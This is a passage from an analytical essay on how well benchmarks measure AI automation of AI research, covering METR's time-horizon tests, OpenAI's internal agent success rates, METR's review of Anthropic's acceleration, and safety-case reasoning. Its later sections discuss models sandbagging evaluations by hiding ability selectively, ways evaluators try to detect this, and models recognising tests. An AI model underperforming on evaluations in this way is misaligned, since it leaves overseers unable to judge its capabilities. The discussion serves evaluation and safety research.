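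Showing the record of a failed project to a new copy of the model could help decide between these explanations. If the copy suggests a promising new direction, the original agent was probably locked into its earlier approach. If it suggests continuing the same approach, the model itself probably lacks the judgement or creativity to find a better one.

The AI reviews are weak evidence of lock-in. A copy of the model that saw only the finished papers kept rejecting them, but both papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer may reject everything. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to show it some good papers too.

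### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks to its time-horizon suite. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in the update that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

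Longer tasks alone don't show which part of research a model is bad at. A model that fails a 100-hour task may have gone wrong at any point, and one that passes may have succeeded because it had a program to check whether each attempt was better than the last. METR therefore also tested models on work that requires judgement.

In one test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test mostly isolates judgement, because the model doesn't have to write the argument, run code or manage a budget, so none of these can explain its failure. But philosophy is very different from machine learning, and a model might be better at judging experiments than arguments. The quality of an argument also has no independent answer key, so a low score may partly mean that the model's standards differ from those of the people it was compared with.

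In another test, which is much closer to AI R&D, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also quotes METR as calling newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

These two statements are hard to reconcile unless their standards differ. A design could meet a minimum standard without being something METR would use. METR's own wording is the better guide to the trend, because a count of useful designs stays at zero while models improve from hopeless to nearly adequate. Neither statement shows that models can design evaluations reliably.

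Failure on the evaluation-design test has more possible explanations than failure on the philosophy test. A design may be useless because the idea is poor, because the model overlooked how an agent could cheat, or because it didn't know what METR already had. The evaluator can supply that missing context by giving the model METR's existing tasks and the reasons for rejecting earlier proposals. Any improvement would show how much of the shortfall came from missing information.

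Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Each result depends on raters' opinions, and different raters might apply a different standard.

### Making diagnosis affordable

Finding which part of research a model fails at takes many more runs than measuring its overall score. To test ideas, coding and interpretation of results separately in a task like InnovationEval, an evaluator might run the model alone, with the paper, with the paper and working code, and with the paper, the code and a full plan of experiments. Five runs of each would take 60,000 GPU-hours at Epoch's budget per run. Shadow evaluations need less computing power but a lot of expert time, because reviewers take days to grade each paper.

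Testing single decisions would take fewer resources. The evaluator could take the record of a finished project, cut it off at the point where the researchers had to choose what to do next, and ask the model whether to continue, run a larger experiment or drop the idea. Fable 5.1's abandoned attempt at SDPO would make a good test case, because people know that the method can work. The test set would also need ideas that deserved to be dropped, because otherwise a model that always recommended continuing would get a perfect score.

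With 100 such decisions, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large weakness. But giving good advice on someone else's project is easier than following it on one's own. The agents in the shadow evaluations received sensible criticism for days and kept the same approach, so a model that does well on single decisions still needs to be tested on a whole project.

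## Comparing test scores with AI use inside laboratories

AI companies can compare test scores with how well agents do the work their own researchers give them every day. OpenAI began publishing figures on this in September 2026, and Google has since published some too. Agents do much worse on these real tasks than the best-known tests suggest. Yet METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be true, because a model that often fails when it works alone can still save people a lot of time.

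### Why tests and real work disagree

Real tasks often lack the full instructions and automatic marking that test tasks have, so a model may do better on tests than on real work. In 2025 METR ran an agent on a few of the open-source tasks from its trial with developers. The agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed a manual review. Reviewers can reject code for poor readability or documentation, which automatic tests don't check.

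Models can also do better in real work than in tests. The person who delegates a task usually knows what agents are good at and can supply context that a test leaves out. Laboratories use models they haven't released and spend heavily on running them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at the company's list prices, and a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more.

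The mix of tasks also affects an agent's success rate, and staff change what they delegate as models improve. Suppose an agent completes 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and its users give it equal numbers of each. Its success rate is 45%. A better model completes 80% and 30%, so its users trust it with more hard tasks, which now make up four-fifths of its work. The success rate falls to 40%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task. If the users had kept the old model and learned to give it four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate would have risen to 60%.

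### What OpenAI and Google measured

In November OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. An agent succeeded if it finished the task without human help. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the time a person would have needed, whereas METR measures how long people take on many of its tasks.

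According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. If researchers gave the newer models harder work, such changes could also have hidden some of the improvement.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's summary.

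| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

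An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Inference code has to work inside a large system that other people depend on, which may be why agents fail at it so often. Monitoring tasks may also tend to be shorter, which would explain part of the difference in success rates. Either way, an agent that can already do most of the monitoring would score low on a suite made up mostly of infrastructure coding.

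Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes. This is higher than the company's own data imply, because he adjusted for failures the model may not have caused, such as those due to ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and malfunctioning tools.

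He then compared these figures with horizons predicted from benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points of ECI. The horizons predicted from ECI were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI (roughly nine hours against 16 minutes) and 41 times as long at Google (roughly six hours against nine minutes).

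Some of the gap may arise because the estimates are based on different people. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, and by one estimate that Naam cites, a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates refer to their own specialists, this could reduce the gaps to about 3.3 and 4.1. Naam accepts this difference but points out that it isn't big enough to explain the gaps fully.

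Using an 80% success rate also makes the comparison fragile. The curve given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 has horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon would then fall to about two and a half minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall proportionally much less, to about 157 minutes. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says that other reasonable adjustments don't change his overall conclusions much. But small errors in the estimated share of impossible tasks can have a large effect on the result.

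Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's published rates suggest this result depends on the success rate chosen. The next table comes from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| Success rate | Implied horizon in March | Implied horizon in October |
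|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That doubling time is shorter than the roughly seven months in METR's original time-horizon paper, but a little longer than the roughly four months of the steeper 2024–2025 trend. The 80% horizon barely grew.

These calculations are rough, because two points can't show whether the curve fits and the 80% figures require extending it far below two hours. The October figure matches Naam's adjusted 16 minutes, but his unadjusted figure is lower, so agents probably fail at short tasks more often than the curve predicts. Ambiguous requests and broken tools would have this effect, since they can ruin a five-minute task as easily as a five-hour one.

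Naam has good evidence that agents are still unreliable on short real tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised. He has weaker evidence that real-world progress is slow. A laboratory that checks the results anyway can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, and progress measured at that success rate has been fast.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR itself described many of the differences between its tasks and real work, and Witkin quotes five of them in his criticism of the time-horizon chart. A program can score every METR task, and the agent doesn't have to work with or against other agents. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

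Witkin thinks METR should have given more prominence to its results on the messiest half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. No model passed more than 30% of those tasks. That figure would have been a better guide to how the tested models would do in ordinary work, but those models date from early 2025 or before, so it is of little use for judging current ones.

Witkin also found that many of the tasks may have leaked into training data. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's first suite. Eleven of these groups had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Any advantage this gives a model doesn't carry over to a laboratory's current problems, because nobody has published the answers.

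He also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour to attempt the tasks, so slower workers earned more. METR tried to counter this by giving whoever completed a task fastest a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $60 an hour would receive $240 for being fastest, but only $120 for spending two extra hours. This gave people a good reason to hurry, though less so if they had no chance of winning. If the payments did make people slower, METR's horizons are too long, and part of Naam's gap comes from how long the humans took.

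METR's David Rein has also stressed how noisy the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is, according to Understanding AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models are improving, regardless of whether people or agents do the work. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

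The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, as quoted by thezvi, would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

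Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. An outside evaluator who can test only public models would therefore have seen less of the acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it is very unsure of this figure. On that estimate, Anthropic would have improved at about 1.18 times its earlier rate without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

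The interviews support a large role for AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people, and that fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that one researcher said colleagues had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with a large role for AI.

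Outsiders can check very little of this argument. METR submitted a report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

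METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, and it had much better access than any outside critic. Its judgement therefore deserves a lot of weight, but less than a published analysis that others could repeat.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

Rodriguez describes a different reading of the AECI scores by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After adjusting for this jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

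The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR itself raised this possibility. Suppose a company's index grew by eight points a year in the first half of the period and 16 in the second, for an average of 12. If growth then stayed at 16, it would seem to have accelerated by a third. Something like this could have happened when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Epoch AI found that the trend for these models was roughly two to three times as steep as for others.

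Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, so it may have been partly catching up. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but there is less sign that its rate of progress has doubled. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024, a ratio of only 1.17. Because the two periods overlap, this ratio probably understates any recent acceleration.

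Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a broader alternative. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't determine how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR thought that hiring, new data and research breakthroughs might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

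The two explanations also overlap, because using agents is expensive. Agent use of $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices comes to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. Imas and Garicano's approach could count this spending as additional input, while METR would attribute the resulting progress to AI.

All of these estimates rely on benchmarks of mostly easy-to-grade tasks, and progress on messier work may have accelerated less. METR's assessment is therefore much stronger evidence that Anthropic is getting better at building models that pass tests than that it is getting better at every part of research.

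### How weak autonomy can go with large acceleration

A test usually gives credit only for a finished task, but partial work can still save a researcher time. If an agent writes most of a program correctly and then gets stuck, the test records a failure, but a researcher who takes over may finish hours earlier than if they had started from nothing.

Some researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed their own ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with every key idea they named, though models often helped carry out those ideas.

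To see how much speed full automation could add, suppose that agents take over a share *s* of the work at no cost in human time, and that people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes 1 − *s* of its former time, so the largest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If agents took over 46% of the work, the ceiling would be 1/0.54, or about 1.85.

| Share of the work taken over | Largest possible speed-up |
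|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 46% | 1.85 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

This formula needs a share of all working time, but OpenAI's 46% success rate is the proportion of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed, out of those that researchers gave them. It therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI's research can go at most 1.85 times as fast. Suppose tasks of that length make up 30% of researchers' work, and researchers delegate half of them. Agents would then take over 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.46, or about 7% of the work, and those tasks alone could make research at most 1.07 times as fast. Tasks of other lengths would raise this limit, but the success rate doesn't measure how much time they take.

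The formula also assumes that nobody checks the agents' work and that AI doesn't help with anything people still do. A fuller version is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{sc + (1-s)/a}$$

Here *c* is the fraction of the original time that people still spend on the work agents take over, and *a* is how many times faster people do the rest with AI's help. Suppose agents take over only 10% of the work, and checking that part takes people a fifth of the time they used to spend doing it. If AI doesn't help with the other 90%, the speed-up is 1.09. If AI lets people do the other 90% 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up is 2.03. Nearly all of the gain then comes from assistance, which a test of autonomous work doesn't measure.

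Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.3. Making every researcher 12 times as productive would then raise the rate by a factor of 12<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2.1. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate, but this doesn't make the staff's answers reliable. When Anthropic published an earlier survey suggesting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

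The amount of code staff produce is a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

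OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. This is far below 12, but the question was hypothetical and the respondents worked at a different company.

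A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly choosing some tasks for researchers to do without agents, as METR did in its 2025 trial with developers. But researchers who would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than lose access to their agents may be reluctant to take part.

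## Using a low score in a safety decision

A company that wants to rely on a low score has to turn it into a claim about risk. The simplest way is an inability argument, in which the company claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) compares this with two alternatives. In a control argument, the company accepts that the model may be capable of harm but claims that monitoring and restrictions would stop it in time. In a trustworthiness argument, the company claims that the model wouldn't attempt the harm even if it could succeed.

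Dassanayake and colleagues expect companies to rely first on a model's inability to cause harm, then on control as models improve, and on trustworthiness once control is no longer reliable. They consider current methods of proving trustworthiness largely insufficient. They were writing about models that manipulate a company's staff, but the distinction applies equally to automated research. A company that keeps relying on a mistaken inability argument may therefore start too late on the controls it needs next.

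### What the argument needs from an evaluation

According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a capability evaluation should produce an upper limit on risk. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it, gets the model to perform as well as possible, and extrapolates from the result to the risk.

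Suppose the measure of risk is how much faster AI systems would improve, and the test consists of eight-hour engineering tasks. A model that fails tasks easier than real research probably can't do the research alone, so a low score can support the claim that it can't replace a company's researchers. The score is much weaker evidence that the model isn't speeding up their progress.

### The developers' thresholds

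A company's safety policy determines which of these claims it has to defend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the automated R&D threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve.

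Anthropic compares this doubling with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet these conditions.

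The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

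The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It has another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Both companies revise their frameworks, so the wording may change.

| Company | Threshold based on assistance or pace | Threshold based on replacing researchers |
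|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast, with AI plausibly responsible for much of it | All research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost |
| OpenAI | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Critical: a superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Any team working on improving AI, at similar cost |

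Task scores are most useful for the last column. OpenAI also used them for its "High" level when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 41 bugs from its own research. But that level concerns how much a model helps people, so an assistant could reach it while failing most long tasks on its own.

The thresholds also require different speed-ups. A company whose progress AI had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

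### Why companies turned to surveys and measured acceleration

A test can't support an inability argument if a model passes almost all of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says this was true of Anthropic's best task-based evaluations by August 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

Staff surveys were one replacement. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* describes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Some people must have given very large answers to pull the mean that far above the median, and the thread's writer suspected that the figures were inflated.

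Anthropic also relied on a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which was one reason METR found the report's argument inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more fundamental objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an updated version that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make, reached the same verdict on the report's adequacy.

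Sample size matters even if everyone answers carefully. If an evaluator asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them, and all 20 say no, up to 14% of all researchers might still say yes, by the bound used earlier for runs of failures. Those who would say yes may be the ones who have learned to use the model best.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The lack of public reports is useful evidence, but a company can't collect it before release.

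Measured acceleration is a more direct way to check a threshold based on pace. It doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity, and it includes the effect of partial help. Its main weakness is that it arrives late, because by the time a benchmark trend steepens, the company has already done the research behind the new models. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged this in a filing for its stock market listing, warning in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards and adding in November that this had already happened.

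### Bounding people and bounding the model

Redwood Research divides elicitation into two kinds, which support different safety claims. In human-bounding elicitation, evaluators try to get at least as much performance out of the model as the people who might use or misuse it could. In generalisation-bounding elicitation, they try to establish how much better the model might perform in deployment if something there triggers behaviour that the test did not.

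| | Human-bounding | Generalisation-bounding |
|---|---|---|
| What could make the score too low | People find better prompts, tools or training | The model behaves differently outside the test |
| Typical method | A skilled team works to raise the score | Training meant to remove sandbagging and other underperformance |
| Claim it supports | These people couldn't get dangerous performance from the model | The model wouldn't show dangerous ability that it hid in the test |

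For the first kind, the evaluator has to compare the team's skill and labour with those of the people it represents. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, whom they would probably outnumber and outperform. This is harder for AI R&D, because the relevant people include the company's own researchers. A few outside evaluators with a month and a fixed budget can't credibly represent them. The company could use some of its best engineers as the test team, but those engineers would then have to prove that their own employer's model was dangerous.

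The result also goes out of date. Redwood doubts that anyone could represent the whole machine learning research community, which keeps inventing better scaffolds and training methods, so it suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. That works as long as the model stays on the company's servers, but the company can't withdraw a model that has been stolen or openly released.

The second kind of elicitation depends on why the model might underperform. One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company has trained to comply even with harmful requests. This training probably removes a general reluctance to do dangerous work, but it may not remove sandbagging on a few strategically important tests, since the model might never have sandbagged during the training. The alternative is to train the model on tasks like those in the test. The evaluator then has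 to show that the model would have underperformed on the training tasks too, and that the training would have corrected this.

Redwood argues that a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. Underperforming on only a few tasks may look suspicious, but if the model underperforms at research generally, it has to keep doing so despite many engineers' efforts to improve it. This makes it less plausible that a model could hide all its AI R&D ability for long, though it could still hold back selectively. When Redwood wrote the essay, it thought models probably couldn't sandbag so selectively. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra have since weakened that assumption.

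Training on human demonstrations can also fail for more benign reasons. On RE-Bench, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to work like a person might stop using a strategy that suited it better.

Neither kind of elicitation can substitute for the other. A highly skilled team may fail to raise the score because the model is sandbagging. And even if training reveals no hidden ability, a scaffold built next month could still double the score.

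### How far a low score should change an estimate

The quality of the elicitation determines how often a capable model would still score low. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to combine that rate with what they believed before the test. Let *C* mean that the model has the dangerous capability and *L* that it scores low:

$$P(C\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(L\mid C)\,P(C)+P(L\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}$$

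The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model has the capability, and 95% of models that lack it score low. If 30% of capable models also score low, the probability after a low score is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.20}{0.30\times0.20+0.95\times0.80}=\frac{0.06}{0.82}\approx 7\%$$

If better elicitation reduces the 30% to 5%, the result is 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3%. The next table gives the result for other starting points.

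| Probability before the test | 5% of capable models score low | 30% score low | 60% score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 7% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 24% | 39% |

Whether 7% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the capability would lead to harm unless the company adopted safeguards, and the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards. The safeguards are then worth having if the probability of the capability exceeds 2%. At 7% the company should adopt them, and at 1.3% it could reasonably do without them. The model got the same low score in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on how good the elicitation was.

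The hardest number to justify is the share of capable models that would score low. An evaluator could estimate it with password-locked models, whose real ability is known. If the elicitation unlocks all 20 models tested, the upper bound on the failure rate is 14%, which gives a probability of about 3.5% in the example. To lower the bound to 5%, the evaluator would need 59 successes in a row. Even then, the bound would apply only to the kind of underperformance that the locks imitate.

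A second low score helps less than it may appear to. If two tests each miss 30% of capable models, and do so independently, the 7% falls to about 2.4%. If both tests miss them for the same reason, such as a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning, the figure stays at about 7%.

### How large a safety margin has to be

A model can be genuinely below a threshold today and above it before anyone tests again. If a model's time horizon is *h*, the threshold is *H*, and horizons double every *d* months, the time left is

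$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

Suppose a company treats some time horizon as its danger threshold, and its best model's horizon is a quarter as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the company's models will reach the threshold after two doublings, or in about seven months.

| Assumption | Time left |
|---|---|
| Measured horizon is correct, doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Better elicitation would double the horizon | 3.6 months |
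| Horizons double twice as fast | 3.6 months |
| Both | 1.8 months |

The margin has to cover the time between assessments. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February, has the company publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The August report assessed models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months later. A company that waits six months between reports and another four for outside review needs a margin of ten months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, its best model's horizon could be at most about 15% of the threshold. Allowing for the possibility that better elicitation would double the model's measured horizon lowers that limit to about 7%.

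This is simpler than any real threshold. None of the three companies' wordings above uses a time horizon, and nobody has established which horizon corresponds to replacing a research team or doubling the pace of progress. Redwood also mentions using a safety margin to allow for imperfect elicitation, but the size of that margin has to be based on evidence about how much capability the elicitation might have missed.

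### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on low task scores for its case on automated R&D. It said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that AI made its research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two, which would leave it below the threshold.

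METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, so "less than a factor of 2" was accurate but hid how close the company was to 2.

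Anthropic's position is worth taking seriously. The figure of 1.97 is below two, and the policy requires more than a fast trend. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, although it thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. METR's view of late 2025 was similar. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

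The cause of the speedup matters because the first of Anthropic's two baselines is how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and AI was responsible for half of the increase. Without AI, progress would still have been about 1.49 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of only about 1.33. If AI was responsible for the whole increase, the factor would be 1.97. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's calculation and still reasonably conclude that it had not met the threshold.

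The case for treating the threshold as crossed is that an early warning should go off too soon rather than too late. An estimate of 1.97 with any realistic uncertainty would fail METR's rule for task scores, which requires the whole 95% interval to fall below the threshold, though that rule isn't part of Anthropic's policy on acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. After reading METR's broader report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

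METR's two conclusions are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the point of serious danger, to give itself time to prepare. Crossing the threshold doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but the company can no longer cite being below it as reassurance. The case for safety then has to rest more on control and trustworthiness. Anthropic already makes this kind of case in the report's section on misalignment, arguing that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

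Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about July. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR disagreed with Anthropic in this review, which is some evidence that it can, but its access still depends on the company's permission.

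On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model also didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

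Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and testing more systematically for misalignment. These measures would be useful whether the threshold was crossed in July or November, but thezvi describes the policy behind them as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check how much acceleration it expects or how soon.

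## Using the scores to forecast automated AI research

Anthropic keeps most of its forecasts private, but several outside groups publish estimates of when AI systems will take over AI research. Many of these estimates began with test scores. The latest score sets the starting level, and the change from one model to the next sets the growth rate. The forecaster then has to guess how much longer it will take to get from passing the test to doing the job. In its simplest form, the forecast adds this gap, *g*, to the earlier formula for the time left before a threshold:

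$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}+g$$

As before, *h* is the best model's time horizon and *d* is the doubling time, but *H* is now the horizon that counts as passing the test. Suppose *h* is eight hours, *H* is a working month of 167 hours, *d* is 3.6 months, and the gap is a year. The forecast is then about 28 months, and the last 12 come from the forecaster's judgement, not from any score.

### Benchmarks and gaps in AI 2027

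The best-known forecast of this kind is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its date came from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which tried to predict when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* defined this as a system that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

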